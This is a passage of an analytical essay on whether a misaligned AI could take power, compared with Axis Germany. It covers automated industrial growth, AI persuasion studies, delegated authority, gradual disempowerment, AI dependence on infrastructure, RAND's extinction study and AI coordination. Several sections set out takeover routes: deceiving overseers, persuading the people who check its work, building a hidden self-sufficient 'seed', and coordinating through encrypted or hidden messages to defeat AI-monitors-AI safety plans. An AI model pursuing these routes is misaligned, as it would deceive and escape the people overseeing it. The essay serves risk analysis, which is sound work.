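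A head start is worth even more if growth speeds up. Tom Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay about the country that leads in AI. In an invented example, two countries are the same size, and each doubles its output in four years, then in two, then in one, and so on, but one starts a year before the other. Four years after it starts, the leader is 19 per cent ahead. After seven years it is twice as large, and nine months later it is almost five times as large. With a constant doubling time, the ratio between their outputs would have stayed the same.

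Davidson describes scenarios in which one country ends up with more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. But he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, so his argument addresses material limits and leaves open the limits that opponents could impose. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation could do it with a long enough head start, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. The commenter also expects rivals to find copying harder, because human employees would no longer know the secrets that spies wanted.

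### Machines that build more machines

No large economy has ever doubled every year, so the seven-year example needs an explanation of how one could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the usual one. Machines already do much of the work in factories, but people have to run and repair them, so a company that buys twice as many machines without hiring anyone gets little extra output. If AI could do the thinking and robots the manual work, the shortage of workers would no longer hold back growth. Robots could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories, power stations and chip plants needed for further growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

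They think output could double every few years or even every few months. In one of their examples, automated factories could copy themselves in two years at full capacity. They use three quarters of their capacity for this, so they grow by 75 per cent every two years and double in about two and a half. In another example, a $100,000 humanoid robot does the job of a worker who earns $50,000 a year. It works almost around the clock, about five times the worker's hours, so it pays for itself in less than six months. This estimate assumes today's wages, which large numbers of robots would push down.

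MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could eventually be much faster still, with doubling times of days or weeks. They point out that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, while an industrial economy has to start from ore and sunlight.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers replaced all human workers and nothing else about production changed. He takes American government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest possible growth rate. If there were only one kind of machine, and the machines produced 70 per cent of their own number each year after replacing those that wore out, the stock could grow by 70 per cent a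 year. In a real economy, steel mills need machinery and making machinery requires steel, so the calculation has to find the mix of industries that grows fastest together.

Binder finds that output could double roughly every year if the economy reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Growth is much slower today because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing more would achieve little without workers to staff the extra factories.

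In *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, Binder shortens his estimate to between four and eight months. Some of the reduction comes from leaving out offices and other things that factories need only because people work there. Some comes from returning to older methods. For example, a steel mill in 1947 used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which would be preferable if labour were cheap. Binder considers several of these adjustments uncertain.

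The table applies the catch-up formula to these rates and to the current average growth rate of robot production. As before, the rest of the world grows at 3 per cent a year.

| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | Years to match the rest of the world from 1% of output | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, with redesigned production | 6 months | 3 | 5 |
| Binder, everything reinvested | 1 year | 7 | 10 |
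| Binder, half reinvested | 20 months | 12 | 18 |
| Current growth in robot production | 3 years | 23 | 34 |

Many economists expect AI to add only a little to growth. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder argues that such forecasts amount to predicting that full automation will not happen, which he accepts may be right. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) supports his view of what full automation would do. It reviews economic models of full automation and finds that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own. The main dispute is therefore whether AI and robots will be able to do nearly all the work.

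### Starting from today's economy

An economy that could double every year would consist largely of mines, steelworks, machine shops and power stations, whereas today's mostly provides consumer goods and services. Binder estimates how long the change would take in *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*. In his simplest version, investors put a share *s* of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests all of its own output and grows at a rate *g*. If each unit of yearly output requires *k* units of capital, the sector is as large as the existing economy after

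T = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

The share of GDP invested is inside the logarithm, so the time total output takes to double changes much less than the share does. Output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13 per cent of GDP a year, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 per cent. The higher figure is roughly what the United States now invests in buildings and equipment. The seven-year example falls within this range.

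A more detailed version of the model follows 71 industries separately. Energy is the slowest essential industry to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Under the most plausible assumptions, energy production takes four to five years to double, and the next doubling takes roughly half as long. The model starts when machines can do all the work, and Binder concedes that investors might take some time to react.

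Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives an average doubling time of about three years across all kinds of robot, with wide variation. Most parts are easy enough to get, but factories can make only enough high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, for about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies that around 17,000 are made a year now. Growing from 17,000 to 10 million a year would take just over nine doublings, or about 28 years at the average pace. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that production could reach 5 to 15 million by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. For that, output would have to double every few months, which depends on companies building new factories quickly.

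### What could slow the growth

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is the best-known account of a very fast transition. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. *AI 2027* holds that AI researchers could get around a shortage of computing power by using it more efficiently. Better software does not make construction any faster, though. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo names physical embodiment and infrastructure as the main bottleneck once AGI exists in data centres.

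Power is the tightest limit in Binder's model. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* estimates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. Machine-tool makers need about a month, while solar power needs about 19 months with present technology. Under Binder's assumptions, an economy that relied on fossil fuels could double in about seven months, but one that relied on solar electricity would need about 17. Fossil fuels could not support the faster rate for long, because building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the remaining oil. Burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate, which would probably matter to the people who owned the power stations, though it might not matter to a misaligned AI.

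Binder thinks better technology could make solar power grow much faster. He sketches a system of very thin panels designed to last one year instead of 25, and calculates that it could double in ten days to a month, even after allowing for factories and transport. This is speculative, because the panels use a type of cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. He also suggests that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might become the limiting factor once power was plentiful.

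Mining looks like a less serious constraint. Over the first several doublings, companies would have to dig poorer ores, and mining a ton of copper or nickel might take two to three times as much equipment as it does now. But Binder finds that this reduces the growth rate very little, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output.

Construction delays do more damage, especially when growth is fast. Suppose that capital produces a fraction *a* of its own value each year, and that new capital takes *L* years to start working. The growth rate is then the solution of

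g = a × e^(−gL)

If *a* is 0.8 and there is no delay, the economy doubles in about 10 months. A three-month delay lengthens this to 12 months and a two-year delay to 22. With the two-year delay, making capital twice as productive would only cut the doubling time from 22 months to 15. A superintelligence that designed better factories would therefore gain much less if it could not also build them faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days by Binder's count, although most factories take one to two years.

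Binder and his readers disagree about chips. One commenter on part 1 argues that makers of the most advanced chips would struggle to double production every year because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Another cites memory chips as an example of such a squeeze. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that extra spending can make up for long lead times. He admits that he has not studied the question in detail.

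His answer also depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. He uses an estimate under which one server with eight chips replaces more than a hundred people, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much as he supposes, the economy would still double in just over two years at current working hours. He accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could seriously slow growth, though he expects further research to bring those costs down quickly.

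Physical limits also slow research, because scientists have to build equipment and wait for experiments to finish. Binder's yearly doubling requires no new science, but it starts only once researchers have developed AI and robots that can do the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. To allow for physical limits, they treat research as 70 per cent thinking and 30 per cent physical work and equipment. If the physical part did not grow, the thinking would have to grow about 43 per cent faster to maintain the same rate of progress.

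Under that formula, extra thinking can make up for almost any shortage of experiments, which is an optimistic assumption about AI. In a footnote, they try a less optimistic version, in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that, on this assumption, it is no longer clear that a century of progress would happen in a decade.

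None of these limits would stop an automated economy from growing, but they could easily stretch seven years into fifteen or twenty. The longer wait would give people more time to discover a misaligned AI or to build an industry it does not control.

### Who would own and control the industry

People would probably build this industry and own it, at least at first, so an AI could gain factories without doing anything that resembled German rearmament. Robots that make houses and solar panels are a business opportunity, and Binder expects heavy investment in them and doubts that governments could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that did not. The growth could still alarm other governments. If output doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much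 as its rival, including weapons.

But an AI that manages a factory for its owners does not control it as Germany controlled the Ruhr. The owners could replace the AI, cut off the power or sell the machines. In a conflict, only the industry that the AI controlled against the owners' wishes would add to its strength, and the rest would add to its opponents' strength.

Let *X* be the output of the automated sector, *Y* the output of everything else, and *c* the share of the automated sector that would side with the AI. The AI commands more output than its opponents only if

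cX > (1 − c)X + Y

or

(2c − 1)X > Y

If *c* is one half or less, the AI never catches up, however fast the sector grows. If *c* is 75 per cent, the seven years in the earlier example become eight, and if it is 60 per cent, about nine. Owners who wanted to stay in control would therefore do better to keep *c* low than to slow the growth slightly. If every robot ran on the same model, *c* might be close to 100 per cent. Owners could keep it lower by using AI systems from several developers, for instance, or by giving each plant a shutdown switch that no AI could operate.

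Human owners might also choose slower growth. One reader of part 1 asks who would buy the output of an economy that doubled every month, and argues that as long as people stay in control, their demand for goods should determine how fast it grows. Another replies that rival states could put any amount of output into an arms race. Binder also expects competition to make companies and countries reinvest most of what they produce. If he is right, owners would be under pressure to give AI more of the work and spend less on checking it.

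Automation would leave fewer people able to notice or resist a change of control. Germany needed French miners and railwaymen to keep working, and an AI that seized ordinary factories would also depend on their workers. In a fully automated plant, the AI would already be doing the work. Binder has a related worry about human governments, which have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. He thinks rulers who no longer needed their citizens could ignore them, as some rulers with large oil revenues do now.

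*AI 2027* shows how human ownership could become worthless. In the darker of its two endings, the superintelligent systems of two rival countries negotiate an apparent peace agreement, but the AI it produces inherits the distorted goals of both systems. The robot economy then grows until people realise it hardly depends on them. In 2030 it begins to spread into the areas where they live, and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

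The scenario is fictional, and its dates depend on many of the growth assumptions already discussed. But the AI in it needs only enough industry to keep itself running once people are gone, because it does not win by producing more weapons than its opponents. That industry might produce far less than the rest of the world does. If a twentieth as much were enough, the sector in the seven-year example would reach that size in less than two and a half years.

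## Gaining control without war

Property, public offices and even whole countries sometimes change hands without a fight, and Germany gained a good deal this way before 1939. The material argument assumes instead that each side keeps what it owns until someone defeats it.

### What Germany gained before the war

In March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, a region bordering France that it had agreed by treaty to keep demilitarised. France had the stronger army but did not use it. Two years later Germany annexed Austria without a battle and took its gold and foreign currency. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany have the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, where the Czechs had built many of their fortifications. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands six months later.

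This last step gave Germany a large supply of weapons. Blumberg, writing for Warfare History Network, counts 469 armoured vehicles, including 298 tanks of a type the Germans renamed the Panzer 35(t). Tank-AFV's *Czech Tanks*, a page on an enthusiasts' site, says Germany captured 244 of these tanks, perhaps because Slovakia, newly and nominally independent, kept the rest. Germany was having trouble producing medium tanks and used the Czech ones as substitutes, according to Tank Archives' *A Trophy from Pilsen* (2021). They were officially light tanks, but History of War's *Panzerkampfwagen 35(t)* says they were as well armed and armoured as early versions of Germany's Panzer III and IV. Blumberg writes that one German division had 112 of them among its 221 tanks in the invasion of Poland.

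When Germany attacked France and the Low Countries in May 1940, about 330 of its roughly 2,400 tanks, or one in seven, were Czech-built. Most of the others carried only machine guns or a 20-millimetre cannon. About a third of the tanks with a larger gun were Czech-built.

Germany also got the factories in working order, because nobody had fought over them. The plant that made the newer Panzer 38(t) had only begun production that March (Tank Archives, 2017), and Tank-AFV gives a total of 1,414 by 1942. The Times's Berlin correspondent valued the Czech National Bank's gold and foreign exchange at £17 million but thought the greatest gain was the farm, arms and industrial equipment, according to a press report from the week after the occupation (*Czech ’Planes*, Papers Past).

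### Why the method stopped working

Germany's opponents gave way partly because they hoped that each demand would be the last. As an invented example, suppose that accepting a demand costs a government 10, while refusing means a war that costs 50. If it accepts and the demands continue, it will have to fight later from a weaker position, at a cost of 80. Let *q* be the chance that this demand is the last. Accepting is cheaper on average if

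10 + 80(1 − q) < 50

which means that *q* is greater than 0.5. A promise to stop is therefore worth territory to an aggressor as long as the other side thinks it more likely than not to be true.

Hitler made such promises. In a speech on 26 September 1938, quoted in an extract from the Nuremberg judgment on the history website PHDN, he said that once the Sudeten question was settled, Germany would have "no more territorial problems" in Europe and he would take no further interest in the Czech state. The occupation of Prague broke both promises. The next month, in a speech reproduced as WW2DB's *No. 21*, he told the German parliament that nobody could regard the Munich Agreement as final. By then Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence, and *q* was close to zero.

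Years of bluffing had also made it hard for either side to recognise a real threat. Overy writes in *The Summer Ends, The War Begins* that when Hitler received the British and French warnings on 1 September 1939, the day he invaded Poland, his valet heard him predict that Britain and France would "chicken out again". The British note set no deadline, so Hitler could not tell whether it was an ultimatum. Many people in France had believed until the invasion that Hitler was bluffing.

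Each gain made Germany stronger but its next promise less believable. If people gave an AI more responsibility each time it did something well, every gain would make the next one easier, at least until somebody discovered the AI had other aims.

### Routes for an AI

Writers on AI risk discuss several ways control could pass to AI systems peacefully. Only some of these depend on a deceptive AI, meaning one that hides its real aims.

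| Route | What the AI gains | Does it need to be deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Influence over what people decide | Yes, if it is working against the people who direct it |
| Money and trade | Equipment, labour and technology | Not for an open exchange, but probably if the AI is misaligned |
| Delegated authority | The right to spend, hire or give orders | Not to receive authority, only to misuse it secretly |
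| Seizure of institutions | Command of a government or army | Not if a group of people is using it to take power |
| Gradual dependence | A growing role in the economy, culture and government | No |

Trade needs the least trust, because each side can often check what it is getting. In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman suggests that an AI that had escaped human control could offer its technology to countries that were behind, in return for robots or data centres under its control. He concedes that there would be "trust issues", but some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to verify. A government could test a new chip design before it built anything for the AI, but it could not test a promise to treat people well once the AI no longer needed them. The AI could also steal money, but Shulman says that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a national army.

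### How persuasive AI already is

The most thorough comparison with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that in a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

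AI persuaders moved people by about 13 points. Every group of humans did worse.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

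The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They then achieved 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. The experiments therefore show what current systems can do with a large volume of argument. They could not test the effect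 of understanding people better than any debater does, which a superintelligence might also be able to do.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. This is only slight evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving a few pence to a good cause is hardly against their interests.

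The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among the 2,782 people who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

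One conversation is not enough to win lasting support. That matters less if the AI needs only a single action, since the charity kept the first donation even though the effect wore off. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. An assistant that a person has relied on for years might benefit from that trust. A misaligned AI might also not need to win over the public if it could persuade the few people who check its work.

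### How much authority people give AI

People may also hand authority to an AI because it is useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push companies to let AI choose investments and suppliers with little human oversight, and that rivalry between states will have a similar effect on governments.

There is little good evidence of how far this has gone. Surveys usually count the organisations that use AI, which is a poor measure of what it may decide or spend without approval. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount it spends unsupervised. In early 2025, they thought that individual people still guided most economic activity, though algorithms made some choices in areas such as trading and logistics.

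Some organisations are willing to go further. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns now let AI hold text conversations with voters. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and said it would eventually decide who wins government contracts. But the decree made Rama responsible for the system, so he kept the formal power to overrule it.

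People with the formal power to stop a system may not use that power. From 2016 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated calculation, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from people on welfare. The calculation spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, which gave wrong results for anyone whose earnings varied. Complaints were widespread within months, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years, and the government eventually refunded or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion of debts. The program was very simple and had no aims of its own, and ministers could have ended it at any time. But they believed it was saving money, and an AI that really did save money would be harder to give up.

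### Taking power through institutions

Hitler's rise to power shows how people can lose the ability to take back authority they have given. In January 1933 President Hindenburg made him chancellor, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. The cabinet's conservatives expected to control him. Hindenburg could dismiss him, and the army was strong enough to remove him. In March, after the Nazis had arrested or intimidated many legislators, parliament gave the cabinet the power to make laws on its own. Hitler then banned all other parties. When Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over the presidency and the army swore an oath to him personally. Within 19 months of his appointment, nobody had both the legal power to dismiss him and the means to do it.

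Hitler still needed soldiers, police and officials to obey him. An earlier attempt to seize power in Germany failed because too few people obeyed its leader. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a right-wing politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after four days.

AI could weaken this protection. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need human agents, who can question or refuse orders. If AI systems ran the police, the army and the civil service, a would-be ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. If the AI were perfectly obedient, it would be a tool for a human coup.

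Even so, a misaligned AI could benefit from a coup led by people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. They would remove the officials and soldiers who might otherwise have stopped the AI. Nobody has attempted such a coup, so this argument is untested, but the conservatives of 1933 made a similar mistake about Hitler, whom they had known for years.

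### Losing control without an enemy

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose control even if no AI deceived anyone or tried to take power. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason, which may matter more, is that these systems have always needed people to function.

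In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Companies need workers, and workers spend what they earn, so the economy produces much of what they want. Governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, as Binder also mentions, and this has given them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. Even harmful ideologies have had to leave enough people alive to spread them. If AI did most of the work, companies, governments and ideologies would all depend less on people. For example, if a government taxed wages and profits at the same rate and labour's share of income fell from 60 to 10 per cent, the share of this tax revenue that came from wages would also fall from 60 to 10 per cent.

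People could try to use one system to correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this may only move the problem from one to the other. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government, which would no longer depend on them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

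The result might look like success for a long time, and each AI system might be doing exactly what its owner asked. In the milder version, people grow richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. He argues that people react to what they think is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore produce major social conflict before the technology arrives. He cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

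History suggests that Jedlička is right to expect resistance, but not that it will succeed. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, and the government sent troops to protect the factories. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 after decades of protest, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. A country can give up a useful technology, but giving up AI might leave it much further behind its neighbours than giving up nuclear power left Germany. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure and limit AI's influence, but they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

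### Trust in place of factories

Shulman doesn't think any single method open to a hostile AI is sure to work, and he thinks an AI would combine several. He says that propaganda is no "magic weapon" and that people strongly resist persuasion. He also accepts that people could physically destroy a misaligned AI's servers until it had either its own infrastructure or control of human society.

Having several methods helps an AI less if a failed attempt can expose it. Suppose that each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, a 30 per cent chance of exposing the AI and ending its efforts, and a 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Without the risk of exposure, five attempts would give the AI a 67 per cent chance of success. With that risk, the chance is 39 per cent, and further attempts could never raise it above 40 per cent. Halving the risk of exposure would help the AI much more than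 adding ten methods would.

While an AI depends on people, their trust limits it more than industrial output does. It can use other people's factories, money and armies as long as they believe it is working for them. Building trust takes few material resources, but an AI could lose it very quickly. If thousands of companies used copies of the same model, proof that one copy had betrayed its owner could lead all of them to withdraw the model's access, though that would take longer if their businesses could not run without it.

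Material limits would bind the AI again as soon as people stopped trusting it, because it would keep only what they could not take back. Germany lost Britain's trust in March 1939 but kept the Czech tanks and factories. An AI that had only passwords and permissions might lose nearly everything within days, but one that already ran an army or its own power stations might not need anyone's trust. Gradual disempowerment does not depend on this kind of trust, because people would only have to believe, perhaps correctly, that the systems did their jobs well.

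## Where a superintelligence would start out weaker than the Axis

Just before the war, Germany, Italy and Japan had armies, factories and about 260 million people, counting their colonies. A misaligned AI would start without these. It would run on its opponents' computers, using their electricity and networks. In this respect, the Axis case may understate how tightly material limits would bind an AI at first.

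### What keeps an AI running

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, described this dependence in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to maintain its buildings and power stations. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations for them. No AI system can do this today.

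The electricity requirement alone is enormous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas about 824, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so running New Carlisle's computers on them would take about 6 million litres a day. Japan had many months of oil left in 1941, but a data centre's reserve fuel typically lasts a few days at most. Some sites have their own gas turbines, but these depend on a pipeline.

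Other supplies matter on different timescales. These are rough figures, since sites vary a good deal.

| What people supply | How long a large data centre could do without it |
|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes, before the servers overheat |
| Electricity or gas from outside | Hours or days, until the reserve fuel runs out |
| Repairs and spare parts | Weeks or months, as failures accumulate |
| New chips | Years, as the old ones wear out |

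Chips would be the hardest item to replace. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that ASML makes about 65 of these machines a year and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver one. ASML itself relies on specialised suppliers, and chip plants are short of technicians to maintain their equipment.

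In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI could take over all this work. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AI systems running, though nobody has counted. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know one machine's quirks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 per cent.

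Until then, an AI that needed a very large data centre would have few places to go. The three biggest sites are all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Smaller sites might be enough for a single copy. In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman considers an 80-terabyte model running on chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. One copy would need 1,000 of these chips working together. Shulman expects an AI could fit many of its abilities into a smaller model, but he still regards the large, easily identified server farms as a weakness early on.

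### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove the hypothesis wrong.

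They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Vermeer thinks that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, some people would survive, because humans are so numerous and widespread. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year, would leave none.

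The greenhouse gas scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report calling the gases "a true extinction threat", although the RAND team could not see what AI would contribute. The team could not rule out the disease scenario, but found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

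Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to survive without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. They also thought that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

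An AI would find it especially difficult to survive without people, because it would have to hunt down survivors after most of its maintainers had died. According to a passage quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" by then. AI Impacts adds that an AI could not be confident of running the whole supply chain until it had tried. If it killed everyone first, it would risk its own survival by relying on skills it had never tested.

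The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control without killing everyone. It cites the Dutch surrender in May 1940, after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI in control of a population could decide later what to do with it.

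The example is less helpful to an AI than it looks, because the German army was already in the Netherlands and an AI would need some comparable threat. But the Observatory is right that RAND set a much higher bar than loss of control. People who had surrendered could keep the power stations running, and Cotra also thinks an AI could plausibly rule while depending on people for essential physical work. Its subjects could then resist by refusing to work, as German workers did when they went on strike against Kapp in 1920.

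### How small an independent industry could be

An AI could escape this dependence by preparing its own industrial base before it revealed its aims. Shulman describes a "seed", a remote site with enough equipment to make tools, then better tools, and eventually a whole economy. An AI with a seed could start a war that destroyed almost everything else, including most of its own copies, and then rebuild, so threats of mutual destruction might not deter it. Shulman thinks the main obstacle is that the seed would have to be "very large with our current technology".

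A seed has to make equipment faster than the equipment wears out. Suppose a tenth of its equipment wears out every year. If the seed makes new equipment equal to 12 per cent of its stock each year, the stock grows by 2 per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years. If it makes only 8 per cent, the stock halves in about the same time.

The seed also has to make every essential part. A site that could produce everything except chips would stop working when its chips wore out, however fast it made steel. Thousands of specialised firms make these parts today, so a seed would need either a copy of much of the modern economy or a simpler way to make the same things. Germany never became self-sufficient, even when it controlled most of Europe's industry.

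Shulman thinks advanced technology could shrink the seed. Flexible machines, like much better versions of today's 3D printers, might make nearly any part, less efficiently than a specialised factory but well enough to keep the site going. Engineered organisms, which would reproduce by themselves, might do some of the work. Lee accepts that sufficiently clever AI systems would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades. Meanwhile, the AI would need laboratories and equipment, most of which would belong to other people.

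### Whether AI systems would act as one

The Coordinated Axis gives three governments the unity that they lacked. Many accounts of an AI takeover give AI systems the same unity without explaining where it comes from. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects to this because he expects competing companies to train different systems, and further training to create differences even between systems built on the same model. He also sees no reason why copies should automatically cooperate, since two identical copies might each want resources for itself and so come into conflict.

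Barnett also compares AI systems with people, companies and countries. Wealth and power are usually distributed very unequally among these, but one rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. He therefore expects AI systems to compete, trade and compromise under laws that developed from today's. If they became better at coordinating, he thinks the change would be gradual enough for people to notice and respond.

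One reply is that developers can already merge models, either by combining their internal settings or by training a new model with the resources of both. Barnett answers that this does not reliably produce a single system that pursues both sets of goals. He is probably right about current methods, but this is weak evidence about what later systems could do.

AI systems might also cooperate without sharing final goals, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Germany. Shulman points out that some safety plans use one AI to police another, and these plans would fail if both AIs preferred a takeover and saw a chance to act together. He thinks they could coordinate through encrypted messages, or through references in web pages and scientific papers that people would not recognise as messages. Barnett accepts that a shared grievance could unite AI systems against people, and suggests giving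 the systems legal rights to reduce that risk.

He finds another argument harder to answer. If AI systems gained a large advantage over people but expected it to be temporary, they would have little time to negotiate a peaceful transfer of power. They might also fear that governments would later confiscate what they had earned. Even quite different systems could then have the same reason to act at once.

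Disunity would still make a secret plan riskier. Suppose a plan needs 100 systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting it to people. If the systems decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is 99 per cent.

Barnett's objection is strong for systems from different developers but weaker for copies of one model. Copies share their training, and Shulman notes that training constantly creates and destroys copies. He thinks goals that persist through this process are unlikely to include much concern for any one copy's survival. If he is right, copies would be less likely to compete with one another, but nobody has shown that this would hold for a superintelligence.

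### The advantages of working inside the opponents' economy

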